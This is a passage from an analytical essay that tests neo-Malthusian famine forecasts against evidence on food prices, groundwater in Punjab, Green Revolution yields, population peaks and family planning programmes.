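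Economists disagreed about how much biofuels contributed to the price rises. Donald Mitchell of the World Bank concluded in 2008 that 70 to 75 percent of the rise since 2002 was due to biofuels and to the low stocks, speculation and export bans he thought they had caused. He attributed the rest to higher energy and fertiliser prices and a weaker dollar. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that the American ethanol mandate had raised staple crop prices by 20 to 30 percent. Their estimate is lower partly because they isolated the mandate, while Mitchell included indirect effects.

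Low stocks made every other cause worse. People cut back little on staple food when its price rises. If, for illustration, a 1 percent price rise reduces consumption by only 0.1 percent, a 2 percent shortfall that stocks cannot cover requires a price rise of about 20 percent. Brown rightly stressed that the average stock had fallen from 107 days of consumption in 1986–2001 to 74 days in 2002–11, and that the United States no longer kept good farmland idle as a second reserve.

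Export bans turned a rise in prices into a panic. World rice harvests were good in 2007 and 2008, yet the price roughly tripled in early 2008 after India and Vietnam restricted exports and the Philippines bought heavily to protect itself. The price fell sharply within months, after Japan indicated it would release rice from its stocks. Will Martin and Kym Anderson later attributed about 45 percent of the rise in rice prices between 2006 and 2008, and almost 30 percent of the rise in wheat prices, to governments trying to shield their own consumers.

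Bad weather played a larger part in the second rise. Drought and heat cut Russia's grain harvest in 2010, and its government banned wheat exports that August. Oil prices also rose again, which raised farmers' costs and made ethanol more profitable. Researchers disagree most about speculation. Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders found little evidence that investment funds had driven up crop prices, while others blamed the funds for part of both peaks. Rice counts against the speculation theory, since few funds traded it and its price rose fastest.

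A neo-Malthusian can accept all this and still argue, correctly, that an export ban would not have caused panic if food had been plentiful. But this argument makes population one of several background conditions. Governments can drop an ethanol mandate or an export ban much faster than they can change the number of people.

### The billion hungry people

In 2009 the FAO announced that more than a billion people were hungry, the highest number on record. Brown relied on this rise in 2012 when he wrote that recent progress against hunger had reversed. He wrote that the number of hungry people had fallen to a low of 792 million in 1997 and had since climbed towards a billion.

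Three months later the FAO withdrew the figure. Its officials said they had used outside data to quickly calculate how many people the economic crisis would leave hungry, according to The Hagstrom Report's *FAO* (2012). FAO's *The State of Food Insecurity in the World 2012* (2012) put the number of hungry people at 898 million in 2004–06, 867 million in 2007–09 and 868 million in 2010–12. The earlier estimate was based on the assumption that the recession would hit poor countries much harder than it did. China, India and Indonesia had also kept increases in their domestic food prices very small. Casey Friedman and a co-author at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, concluded that there had been no spike in hunger in 2007–09.

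That conclusion depends on the FAO's method, which estimates whether people habitually get enough calories over a year and so largely misses shortages that last only a few months. The method also assumes a low level of physical activity, though many poor people do hard manual work, and it ignores families that keep up their calories by eating worse food or not paying school fees. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the full price rise reached consumers in many countries, the number of hungry people grew from 205 million in 2004–06 to 234 million in 2010–12. The FAO also found that worldwide progress against hunger had almost stopped. The revision refutes the claim that hunger surged to a record, but it does not show that the price rises were harmless.

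### Scarcity or a temporary shock

Prices and stocks in the years after a price peak can show whether food has become permanently scarce, but the peak alone cannot. If bad harvests and export bans caused the peak, the real price should return to its old level within a few years as farmers plant more and governments rebuild their stocks. If a new source of demand such as ethanol caused it, the real price should settle at a higher level. If farmers cannot keep up with population growth and land damage, the real price should keep rising even after good harvests, and stocks should stay low.

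The table corrects the FAO index for inflation with US consumer prices, rounding the results to the nearest ten.

| Period | FAO index (2014–16 = 100) | Real price (2002–04 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–04 | 59 | 100 |
| 2006 | 73 | 110 |
| 2008 | 118 | 170 |
| 2009 | 92 | 130 |
| 2011 | 132 | 180 |
| 2016 | 92 | 120 |
| 2020 | 98 | 120 |
| March 2022 | 160 | 170 |
| November 2026 | 132 | 120 |

By 2016 about three-quarters of the real increase had disappeared, leaving prices a fifth above their 2002–04 level. This remaining increase looks lasting, and it fits a permanent new demand for fuel and feed better than a worsening shortage. It probably also overstates the change, because commodity prices around 2002 were the lowest in Grantham's century of data. In September 2012 the Earth Policy Institute (2012) said that food prices were "slated to climb higher". When Brown (2015) presented the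 same argument in *Full Planet, Empty Plates* to the Carnegie Council in May 2015, the index was about a quarter below its 2012 average.

Prices jumped again during the pandemic and reached a record in March 2022, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. In real terms that peak was slightly below the average for 2011. By November 2025 the index had fallen to 125.1, according to FAO (2025). Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Food Prices Extend Monthly Fall in November* (2026) reported an index of 132.0 in November 2026, 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but 17.6 percent below the 2022 peak. That is almost exactly the average for 2011, but American consumer prices have risen by more than 40 percent since 2011, so food on world markets is roughly 30 percent cheaper in real terms.

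Cereal stocks also recovered. In November 2025 FAO (2025) expected world stocks to reach a record, and by February 2026 it thought they might be the largest in 25 years relative to use (FAO, *Food Price Index*, 2026). China holds a large share of this grain and might not sell it in a crisis, so importing countries cannot count on the full reserve. Fertiliser and fuel were expensive in late 2026, rice prices were rising, and FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero, warned against complacency.

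In 2011, Brown and Grantham could have made their claims about food testable by naming a price and a year. For example, they could have predicted that the real food price index would still be above its 2011 average in 2020, regardless of the harvests in between. In 2020 the index was about a third below its 2011 average.

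## The claim that the Green Revolution only bought time

Cheap grain and full granaries show that farmers are growing enough food now, but not that they can keep doing so. Defenders of the famine forecasters can accept every harvest figure since 1968 and still argue that the new crops only postponed the famine. Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, made an early version of this argument.

### Borlaug's breathing space

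In his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Borlaug called the gains "a temporary success in man's war against hunger" that had given people "a breathing space". He thought the programme could feed the world for the next three decades if governments carried it through, but that the success would be "ephemeral only" unless people also curbed "the frightening power of human reproduction".

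Borlaug's forecast depended on people slowing population growth, and they went a long way towards doing so. He was confident that they would recognize the danger and act within two decades. The world's total fertility rate fell from nearly five in 1970 to a little over three in 1990. Borlaug had warned that the population would reach 6.5 billion by 2000 if it kept growing at 2 percent a year, and it reached about 6.1 billion. At the end of the three decades covered by his forecast, real grain prices were near a historic low.

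Paul Ehrlich set a shorter limit. In 1971 he gave the new varieties "a decade or two" at most, so the reprieve should have ended by 1991. In their 2009 essay the Ehrlichs conceded that the Green Revolution had been a "medium-term success" but argued that it had left later generations with serious problems. Ehrlich had made the argument early enough for it to be more than an excuse, but his deadline passed and the Ehrlichs did not set a new one in 2009.

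The claim that the Green Revolution only bought time combines two arguments. The depletion argument is that high yields depend on stocks of water, soil and minerals that farmers are using up. The Malthusian argument is that more food leads to more people, who eat the surplus until hunger returns. Either could be true without the other. Farmers could still drain an aquifer after births fall, and a population could outgrow farms that use only renewable water.

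### Groundwater in Punjab

Borlaug reported with approval that Indian farmers had sunk about 70,000 private tube-wells in the 1969–70 season, which brought irrigation to another 1.4 million hectares. Rain and seepage from canals replace some of the groundwater each year. If farmers pump out more than that, the water table falls, and they have to drill deeper and use more power. Harvests can keep rising for decades while the groundwater shrinks, because they don't suffer until the water becomes too deep or too salty to use.

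Punjab, where the Green Revolution in India began, is the clearest case. India's Central Ground Water Board compares the groundwater pumped each year with the amount that is naturally replenished and can safely be pumped. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a Reserve Bank of India table, those for 2025 from NDTV, and the latest from the environmental magazine Down To Earth.

| Assessment of Punjab | Pumped (billion cubic metres) | Safely extractable (billion cubic metres) | Pumped as a share of extractable |
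|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 27.80 | 16.98 | 164 percent |
| 2024 | 27.66 | 17.63 | 157 percent |
| 2025 | 26.27 | 16.80 | 156 percent |
| 2025–26 | 26.32 | about 17.3 | 152 percent |

About a third of the water Punjab pumps therefore comes out of the stock. Irrigation takes 95 percent of the total. The ratio has improved, and *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that the number of over-exploited blocks, the small areas into which districts are divided, fell from 115 to 110 in two years as canal water reached more farms. But farmers pumped slightly more in the last year, so the latest improvement comes from a higher estimate of what they can safely take. In a report from Punjab, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) says that the 2026 monsoon then brought 41 percent less rain than normal and that groundwater is 300 feet down in some places.

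Rajasthan pumps about 150 percent of its safe limit, and Haryana pumped 136 percent in the 2023 assessment. India as a whole pumps only 61 percent, and 73 percent of its assessment areas count as safe, according to Construction World's *Groundwater Extraction at 60.63% in India in 2025*. But the national average doesn't help farmers in Punjab, who can't irrigate with groundwater from Bihar. Outside India, Scott Jasechko and colleagues compiled measurements from about 170,000 wells and reported in 2024 that water levels were falling faster than before in 30 percent of the aquifers they could compare over four decades. In others, the decline had slowed or reversed.

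It is harder to say how much food depends on the overpumping. Punjab grows about 30 million tons of rice and wheat a year. If it cut pumping by a third and its harvest fell in proportion, India would lose some 10 million tons, or about 3 percent of its grain, though this is a crude estimate for one state. In 2021, Meha Jain and colleagues considered a harsher case, in which farmers in all of India's depleted regions lost all their groundwater. They estimated that the area under winter crops would fall by up to 20 percent nationwide and by up to 68 percent in those regions. Replacing the wells with canals would reduce the national loss to about 7 percent.

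Even the harsher case, though it would ruin many farmers, is far from the famines Ehrlich predicted. India also has grain to spare, since it exports around 20 million tons of rice a year. Much of Punjab's overpumping results from policy. The state gives farmers free electricity for their pumps, and the government buys their rice at a guaranteed price, so they grow a crop that needs a lot of water in a fairly dry place. Khambete's *From grain to groundwater* also links the depletion to energy subsidies and argues that different crops and water-saving methods could make farming there sustainable. The Ehrlichs' general point about leaving harm to later generations is right in Punjab, but some of the water is used to grow rice for export rather than to feed India's population.

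### Fertiliser, soil and yields

The new crops also needed far more fertiliser. According to Borlaug, India's nitrogen consumption rose from 58,000 tons in 1950–51 to 1.2 million tons in 1969–70. The American researcher Glenn Davis Stone wrote in *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023) that Indian farmers used 8 kilograms of fertiliser for each ton of food in 1965 and 44 kilograms in 1980. This average was bound to rise somewhat, because most Indian fields got no fertiliser in 1965.

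Heavy use of fertiliser is expensive and polluting, but not necessarily temporary. Factories take nitrogen from the air, which cannot run out. They now use natural gas to do it, and although gas is finite, hydrogen made from water could replace it at a higher cost. Phosphate has to come from mines. The US Geological Survey counts about 74 billion tons of phosphate rock in reserves, enough for roughly three centuries of mining at the present rate, though Morocco controls most of it.

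Stone notes that people eventually eat only 17 percent of the fertiliser farmers apply worldwide. Much of the rest washes into rivers and seas, where it feeds algae that smother other life, and making and using fertiliser adds to global warming. Down To Earth's *State of Water* reports abnormal levels of nitrate, a common product of fertiliser, in the groundwater of 409 Indian districts. Some of this serious damage will outlast the farmers who caused it, but it does not by itself reduce harvests. Because so much fertiliser is wasted, farmers could use much less of it without growing less food.

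The evidence on soil is mixed. Intensive farming has left some soils salty or short of minor nutrients such as zinc. But Borlaug described the land before the Green Revolution as "tired, worn out, depleted of plant nutrients", so the old methods had not preserved it either. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines has grown two or three crops of rice a year on the same field since the 1960s. Yields there fell for about two decades, which looked like soil exhaustion, but they recovered after researchers changed the amount and timing of nitrogen applications in the 1990s.

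World cereal yields have risen in roughly a straight line, from about 1.4 tons per hectare in 1961 to more than 4, when they should have levelled off by now if farmers were generally exhausting their land. Because the gains are steady while the total grows, the percentage growth rate has fallen to around 1 percent a year, but population growth has fallen below that. However, Deepak Ray and colleagues found in 2012 that yields had stagnated, collapsed or never improved on between 24 and 39 percent of the land under maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, depending on the crop.

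### Whether more food led to more people

The Malthusian argument is easier to test, because some countries gained much more from the new crops than others. If more food leads to more people, population should have grown faster in the countries that gained most. Gollin, Hansen and Wingender tested this in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) with data from 90 developing countries.

The three economists recorded when breeders released the first high-yield variety of each crop. These releases came in 1965 for wheat, 1966 for rice and maize, and the early 1980s for millet, sorghum and cassava. Within each country and year, they then compared the yields of crops that had new varieties with those of crops that did not. After a release, a cereal's yield grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster than it otherwise would have.

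Next they estimated how large a boost each country should have received, given the crops it grew before the Green Revolution. Countries that grew rice and wheat should have gained earlier and much more than those that grew cassava and sorghum. International research centres bred most of the early varieties, and they did not choose crops based on which countries were about to prosper. Differences in the predicted boost therefore work somewhat like the treatment in an experiment.

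By 2010 the new varieties had raised yields of food crops by 44 percent in the average country, before counting any shift of land and labour. Deaths fell, especially among infants, as the Malthusian argument predicts. But births fell by more than deaths, so population grew more slowly in countries with larger yield gains. Gollin and colleagues estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, the developing world would have had 223 million more people in 2010, about 4 percent of its population, and 17 percent less income per person. Education also improved, which suggests that parents were having fewer children and spending more on each.

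They also found that higher yields reduced the land under food crops, or at least slowed its growth. This matters for the depletion argument because uncleared forest is a resource that the new crops preserved. They did not estimate the cost of pollution or lost groundwater.

The population result is less secure than the result for yields. Countries that got a larger boost from the new seeds had faster population growth before the seeds arrived, and the pattern reversed only in the 1980s. When Gollin and colleagues adjusted for the earlier trends, the effect became slightly stronger. It was strongest in rice-growing countries, many of them in Asia, where governments were promoting family planning in the same years, so the estimate may include some of the effect of those programmes. Gollin had served on a panel that assessed the research centres' work. But the Malthusian argument requires the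 new seeds to have greatly increased population growth, and the study found no sign of that.

### When world population will peak

The population growth that was supposed to exhaust Borlaug's three decades of food probably won't continue for much longer. The United Nations projects in *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The UN gives an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from 30 percent a decade earlier, according to ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates*. It also expects 700 million fewer people in 2100 than it did ten years before (United Nations, 2024).

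Some demographic forecasts are lower still. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026. Replacement is the level at which each generation just replaces itself, usually given as 2.1 children per woman, but they put it at about 2.2 for the world because more children die young in poor countries. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. One of their reasons is that 37 countries recently recorded about 9 percent fewer births than the UN had projected.

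These are forecasts too, and the famine forecasters went wrong by extending a current trend for decades. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick admit that none of the usual explanations, such as housing costs or women's education, accounts for the decline. They offer only the conjecture that modern life "makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap", which is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Without a well-tested cause, nobody can be sure that the decline will continue. IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, gives a central projection of 4.2 billion people in 2300 in *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), but its scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion.

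The next sixty years matter more for the claim that the Green Revolution only bought time. To keep up with the UN's central population projection, harvests would have to grow by about a quarter by the mid-2080s, or roughly 0.4 percent a year. Richer diets would require faster growth, and some of that growth would have to come with less groundwater. This is still much easier than the task in 1968, when many poor countries had to double their food supply in 20 to 35 years.

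### Historians who doubt that the seeds prevented a famine

Borlaug's admirers credit him with saving a billion lives, while the Ehrlichs thought he had only delayed a disaster. Both views assume that India was heading for mass famine and that new wheat stopped it. Borlaug shared this assumption, telling his Nobel audience that widespread famine in southern Asia had "appeared inevitable only five years ago", but several historians now doubt it.

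Stone argues that India imported wheat in the 1960s because of its government's choices, not because it had too many people. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, put heavy industry first. The United States offered surplus grain on easy terms, which gave city workers cheap food, and the government encouraged farmers to grow export crops. Farmers moved millions of acres from rice to jute. A drought followed in 1965–67, and harvests would have recovered when it ended, with or without Mexican seed.

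Stone accepts that there was a wheat boom but attributes it largely to the higher price the government began to pay. Farmers planted more wheat and less of other crops, and growth in rice, maize and pulses slowed. In the 2023 essay he writes that total grain production merely resumed its earlier rate of growth. In a 2019 commentary, which the anti-GM campaign site GMWatch (2019) reprinted, he gave a bleaker account, in which growth slowed from 2.8 percent a year to 1.9 percent. GMWatch concluded in its headline that the Green Revolution had saved no lives.

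Other historians also credit factors besides Borlaug's wheat. Parts of Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals, improved seed and farmers who owned their land, as The Wire notes in a review of Prakash Kumar's *A History of India's Green Revolution*. Indian crop research was becoming more centralised before Borlaug shared his wheat, according to *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Marci Baranski. Baranski argues that the new approach favoured larger farmers. The British Institute of Development Studies considers groundwater, price policy and government grain purchases at least as important as the seeds.

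Indian official statistics support part of this claim. Between the harvests of 1965 and 1970, the wheat area grew by about 24 percent and the yield by about 32 percent, so roughly two-fifths of the increase in production came from planting more wheat. The grain available per person, including imports, fell from about 480 grams a day in 1965 to about 455 in 1981. Over those years, the Green Revolution allowed India to feed some 200 million more people almost as well as before, with far less imported grain.

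The main weakness in Stone's case is the assumption that production would have kept growing at its old rate without the new methods. Indian farmers expanded their fields by about 12 percent in the 1950s, but by 1970 there was little good land left to plough, and the sown area did not grow in the next decade. To keep production growing near its old rate, they had to get more from each hectare. Higher prices alone could not have achieved that with tall wheat, which falls over when heavily fertilised. Better seeds were not enough either, as Borlaug acknowledged when he said there was no "miracle variety" and attributed much of the success to fertiliser, credit and a fair price for grain.

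Gollin and colleagues also found that the average yield of all food crops together rose most in the countries with the largest predicted boost. This suggests that wheat didn't gain only at the expense of other crops. If it had, their comparison between crops would exaggerate the benefit, because moving water and fertiliser from lentils to wheat widens the gap between the two without producing more food overall. The result is an average over 90 countries and doesn't prove that India followed the pattern, but it makes Stone's doubt that the new methods produced any extra food hard to accept as a general rule.

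Stone's argument about famine is stronger. Slower growth in harvests would have meant more imports, higher prices and more chronic hunger, but not necessarily mass starvation. India's relief system had largely prevented that in Bihar in 1967, before the new wheat could have made much difference. In the usual account, the Green Revolution prevented a famine, so the forecasters were right about the danger and wrong only about the remedy. But if no mass famine was coming, they were wrong about the danger too, and the new seeds did not postpone one.

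### A dated test of borrowed time

Harvests alone cannot yet settle the depletion argument, because both its supporters and its critics expect good crops while the wells still work. Another record harvest in Punjab should therefore hardly change anyone's mind. Harvests would be more useful evidence once the water runs short or farmers stop overpumping.

According to The Tribune, the Central Ground Water Board warned that, at the pumping rate in its 2023 assessment, Punjab would exhaust its groundwater down to 100 metres by 2029, and the water would drop below 300 metres ten years later. Farmers have since reduced their pumping by about 5 percent, so this may happen slightly later. The warning is about water, and testing whether the Green Revolution only bought time also requires evidence about food.

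One reasonable test would compare India's average cereal harvest per person in 2035–39 with the average for 2021–25. A fall of more than 10 percent would confirm the depletion argument for India if the country was also importing grain every year and failed wells accounted for most of the loss. A smaller rice crop would not count as confirmation if it fell because the government had paid farmers to grow something else. The argument would fail if Punjab, Haryana and Rajasthan had cut pumping to the safe limit by then and India still grew as much grain per person. If harvests held up only because farmers were still draining the aquifers, the question would remain open.

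The natural time to test the claim for the whole world is when population peaks. The Green Revolution will have bought enough time if farmers can then grow at least the present 360 kilograms of cereals per person without drawing down the major aquifers. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick forecast that the peak will come around 2056, and the UN forecasts it about thirty years later.

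## The claim that the warnings helped avert famine

Borlaug's breathing space was only useful if people had fewer children, and over the following decades they did. Some of Ehrlich's admirers give the warnings part of the credit. In their view, *The Population Bomb* was a self-defeating forecast, one that fails to come true because people act on it. If a radio station predicts a traffic jam on a bridge and enough drivers take the tunnel instead, the bridge stays clear, but that doesn't mean the station was wrong.

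A forecaster can make this defence whenever a predicted disaster doesn't happen, so it needs evidence. For it to hold, the danger must have been real, people must have acted because of the warning, and their actions must have been enough to prevent the disaster. Ehrlich's admirers rely on a chain of causes: *The Population Bomb* raised concern about population growth, the concern led to birth control programmes, the programmes lowered births, and the smaller population had enough to eat.

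### Who has claimed credit

In their 2009 essay, the Ehrlichs said only that they had partly achieved the book's goal, and asked how far it had helped to lower the American birth rate. In a March 2026 tribute on the website Resilience, an environmental writer goes further. He credits them with influencing activists, the policy makers who paid for birth control, and young people who then had smaller families, and he counts this influence among the reasons the famine did not come. He had read the book after seeing Ehrlich on television as a teenager, and later decided with his wife not to have children.

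Population Connection, the advocacy group that Ehrlich co-founded in 1968 as Zero Population Growth, makes a more modest claim. *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing* (Nater, 2026) credits him with a major role in launching the population movement and reports his argument that he meant the warnings to prevent "horrific outcomes". But *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death* (Nater, 2026) attributes the absence of mass starvation to a "dramatic increase in crop productivity", not to fewer births. *Reflecting on Paul Ehrlich's legacy* (Nater, 2026) gives the same explanation. The group does not claim that smaller families averted famine, although it has every reason to. Its magazine, *The Reporter* (2008), noted that the world had gained three billion people since *The Population Bomb* came out.

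### A famine that nobody could prevent

This defence is hard to reconcile with the prologue to *The Population Bomb*, in which Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions would starve whatever crash programmes anyone began. A warning can help avert a famine only if people are able to prevent it. An admirer who says that birth control programmes prevented the famine is therefore saying that the prologue was wrong, even if the book prompted those programmes.

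Ehrlich's account of population growth also implied that birth control could do little to prevent famine in the 1970s. He pointed out that more than 40 percent of people in poor countries were under 15, and he expected them to produce "the greatest baby boom of all time" within a decade. Birth control could reduce the number of small children in the 1970s, but not the number of people old enough to eat an adult's ration, all of whom had been born before the book appeared.

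The book did contain a warning that people could keep from coming true by heeding it. David Brower, who ran the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, wrote in the foreword that there was still "a chance to exert control in time". Ehrlich's warning about mankind breeding itself into oblivion also applied only if births stayed too high, so lower births could avert the disaster without discrediting him. But he set no deadline, so nobody can tell whether people have averted the danger or whether it is still to come.

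### Births before and after 1968

Ehrlich reached a large audience. The Overpopulation Project's tribute, *Goodbye Paul Ehrlich*, reports that Johnny Carson, the host of *The Tonight Show*, said Ehrlich's first appearance brought in more mail than any previous guest's. Ehrlich returned to the show more than 20 times. One reader commented under the tribute that they had learned about overpopulation from Ehrlich's book as a child and never had children. Such stories are believable, but people unmoved by the book had less reason to comment.

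But the American birth rate was already falling. HowStuffWorks' *How Zero Population Growth Works* reports that American women were having more than 3.5 children on average early in the 1960s. The rate was about 2.5 in 1968 and reached a low of about 1.7 in 1976, so more than half of the fall came before *The Population Bomb* could have had any effect. The contraceptive pill had been on sale since 1960. Ehrlich himself mentioned the low birth rates of the late 1960s in his 1971 edition.

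Even if the book caused the entire fall in American birth rates after 1968, it would have made little difference to the world's food supply. If American women had continued to have children at the 1968 rate, the country would have had roughly 17 million more births by 1985, equal to about 0.35 percent of the world's population. Americans use much more grain per person than the world average, mostly as animal feed. At three times the average, those extra people would have used about 1 percent of the world's grain harvest.

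Family planning programmes in poor countries began before *The Population Bomb* appeared in 1968. *Population control policies and fertility convergence* (De Silva and Tenreyro, 2017) traces the population control movement to the years after the Second World War. In 1952 India began the first national programme, and John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council to support research and give technical help. Sweden started paying for family planning in Ceylon, India and Pakistan in 1962, and large-scale funding followed in the mid-1960s. The US Congress set aside $35 million for family planning abroad in 1967.

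American spending on these programmes then more than tripled by 1972, and Ehrlich may have helped persuade Congress to pay for them. By 1976, 40 countries with 58 percent of the world's people had policies to reduce births. World fertility, which had stayed near five children per woman for most of the 1960s, fell quickly after 1970. This timing fits some influence from the book, but it also fits the expansion of programmes that governments had begun earlier.

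Costa Rica shows how easily a family planning programme can get credit for a fall in the birth rate that began without it. Ehrlich calculated that the country's population would double between 1966 and 1983 if its growth continued, but it grew by only about 60 percent. Costa Rica had some of the best-funded family planning in the world, at more than two dollars per inhabitant. However, its birth rate had started to fall around 1960, several years before the national programme opened.

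Ehrlich had also scorned the kind of programme that most governments adopted. Derek Hoff recalls in The Conversation that mainstream advocates wanted better access to family planning, while Ehrlich wrote that spacing births would not save children from hunger, nuclear war or plague. Richard Nixon set up a national commission on population growth in 1970, when public concern was near its height, but two years later he rejected its advice on abortion and on contraception for teenagers. Hoff thinks the book's impact was fleeting and may even have harmed the population movement. Philip Cafaro of The Overpopulation Project, who admired Ehrlich, partly agrees. He thinks the predictions of starvation drew attention to population at first but damaged Ehrlich's credibility when they failed.

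### What family planning programmes achieved

The programmes can have averted famine only if they lowered births. The best-known test of whether they did began in October 1977 in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh. Trained local women visited married women in half of the villages every two weeks and offered them a choice of free contraceptives, while the other villages had only the ordinary government services. Pritchett (1994) reports in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies* that the share of women using contraception in the programme villages rose from 7 to 33 percent within 18 months. By 1980 the fertility rate there was 5.1 children per woman, 24 percent lower than the rate of 6.7 in the other villages.

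In *Family Planning as an Investment in Development*, Joshi and Schultz (2007) compared 141 villages and found a smaller difference of about 15 percent by 1982. The programme also provided health care for mothers and children, which may have contributed to the difference by making parents more confident that their children would survive. The organisers also did not choose the villages at random. Still, a gap this large, opening so soon after the visits began, is hard to explain without the programme.

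Lant Pritchett, then an economist at the World Bank, accepted that result but thought ordinary programmes could not match it. By 1994 a 35-year-old woman in the programme area would have received more than 300 visits. The core services cost about $8 a year for each woman of childbearing age, or 5 percent of Bangladesh's income per person. Relative to income, that was 35 times what Asian governments typically spent. Pritchett calculated that providing the same service worldwide would have cost over $40 billion a year, eight to ten times actual spending. He may have been too pessimistic about whether the programme could be copied. Bangladesh later built a cheaper version into its national programme, and fertility there fell from more than six children per woman to just over two while the country was still poor.

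Pritchett mainly argued that couples have roughly as many children as they want. He used household surveys in which women in poor countries reported their ideal or desired number of children. In Sri Lanka in 1987, women were having 2.6 children and wanted 2.2, while in Cameroon in 1978 they were having 6.4 and wanted 6.1. Differences in desired fertility accounted for about 90 percent of the differences in actual fertility between countries, and he thought family planning explained at most 5 percent. In 17 countries with two rounds of surveys, fertility fell by an average of 1.08 children and desired fertility by 1.32. If better access to contraception had been the main cause, actual fertility should have fallen by more than desired fertility, because women would have avoided births they did not want.

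Mothers may be reluctant to say they did not want a child they already have, which would make the two numbers match artificially. Pritchett tried to correct for this by using whether women wanted any more children instead, and got nearly the same result. Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, agreed with him that social and economic conditions were very important but disputed his conclusion that the programmes' effect was small.

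Pritchett's argument also has a gap, because governments tried to change how many children people wanted. According to De Silva and Tenreyro, programmes that only supplied contraceptives had disappointing results in the 1950s and 1960s, and governments then began advertising small families. South Korea told couples to "stop at two, regardless of sex", and India put slogans on buses and buildings. If those campaigns worked, they would have lowered desired fertility, and Pritchett's method would not count that as an effect of the programmes. His finding is strong evidence against the idea that a shortage of contraceptives explained high birth rates, but much weaker evidence that the programmes as a whole had little effect.

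De Silva and Tenreyro think that the programmes were central. They found that by 2013 women had about two fewer children than women in equally rich countries had had in 1960, so rising incomes alone cannot explain the fall. The countries that had adopted a policy of lowering births by 1976 started with the highest fertility and ended with the second lowest of four groups. Across 37 countries, after allowing for changes in income, schooling, city living and infant deaths, a doubling of funding per person went with an additional fall of about 0.3 children per woman. (Their text gives a far larger effect, a 5 percent fall in fertility for every 1 percent of extra funding, but this misreads their own regression and overstates the result about a hundredfold.)

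They acknowledge that such comparisons cannot establish cause and effect. Governments may have spent more on family planning where couples already wanted fewer children. Brazil's fertility also fell steeply, although its military government opposed birth control in the 1970s. Private groups provided contraception there, and fertility fell faster in regions that received a television network whose soap operas featured small, glamorous families. De Silva and Tenreyro (2020) concluded from a later simulation in *The Fall in Global Fertility* that births would have fallen without the programmes, but much more gradually.

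This evidence makes it likely that the programmes sped up the fall in births, but nobody has measured the effect well. Anyone who credits the warnings with bringing about the programmes should also count the programmes' abuses, above all in India. A 1977 NBC report included in Retro Report's film put the number of sterilisations there at more than eight million, many of them forced.

### How much food the missing births saved

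The last step in the chain, from fewer births to no famine, is the easiest to check. The world had 3.56 billion people in 1968, and the population was growing by about 2.1 percent a year. If it had kept growing at that rate until 1985, the end of the period in Ehrlich's first famine forecast, it would have reached

3.56 billion × 1.021¹⁷ ≈ 5.07 billion.

The actual population in 1985 was about 4.86 billion, so slower growth had reduced it by some 210 million people, or about 4 percent. Over the same 17 years, the world's cereal harvest grew by about 57 percent. The table shows how much grain there was per person, and how much there would have been if only population growth had slowed or only the harvest had grown. It counts rice before milling.

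| Case | Population (billions) | Cereal harvest (million tons) | Cereals per person (kilograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.56 | 1,160 | 326 |
| 1985, actual | 4.86 | 1,820 | 374 |
| 1985, if population growth had not slowed | 5.07 | 1,820 | 359 |
| 1985, if the harvest had not grown | 4.86 | 1,160 | 239 |

Each person would still have had 10 percent more grain than in 1968 if population growth had not slowed. If the harvest had not grown, each person would have had 27 percent less, and mass famine would have been a serious possibility. The calculation slightly overstates the effect of birth control, since most of the additional people would have been children, who eat less than adults.

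Even if the population had grown by 2.5 percent a year throughout, it would have been 5.4 billion in 1985, with 336 kilograms of cereals per person, still more than in 1968. A defender could argue for this higher rate instead of 2.1 percent, because death rates were falling and the population would have grown faster if births had not fallen too.

India, the forecasters' chief example, is even stronger evidence against this defence than world averages, which can hide a shortage in one country. Its census recorded population growth of 24.8 percent between 1961 and 1971 and 24.7 percent between 1971 and 1981. India got through the decade in which forecasters had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve, and its population growth barely slowed.

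Most of the slowdown happened in China, whose population had been growing by about 2.6 percent a year in the late 1960s. At that rate, China would have had about 150 million more people in 1985, which is nearly three-quarters of the worldwide shortfall of 210 million. The Chinese government began a strong campaign for later marriage and fewer children in the early 1970s, and few of its officials could have read American books like Ehrlich's during the Cultural Revolution. Nater reports that some critics blame Ehrlich for the one-child policy, but the policy began only in 1979, after much of the slowdown had already happened.

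Ehrlich's share of the credit must be smaller still. Suppose that birth control programmes caused half of the slowdown, that public alarm caused half of what the programmes achieved, and that Ehrlich caused half of the alarm. With these shares, which are invented and probably generous, his book would have reduced the world's population in 1985 by about 26 million people, or half a percent.

Lower birth rates have mattered much more since then, because their effects compound. If the population had grown by 2.1 percent a year until 2026, there would now be nearly 12 billion people instead of about 8.3 billion, and feeding them would be far harder. The programmes deserve some credit for the slower growth. But this benefit came later, so it cannot explain why famine did not kill hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s.

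### Alarm and farm research

A more plausible version of the defence is that fear of famine helped attract funding for the new crops that produced larger harvests. The people who worried about population were often the same people who funded those crops. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had backed the Mexican wheat programme since the 1940s, was also an early funder of population research. It set up the International Rice Research Institute with the Ford Foundation in 1960.

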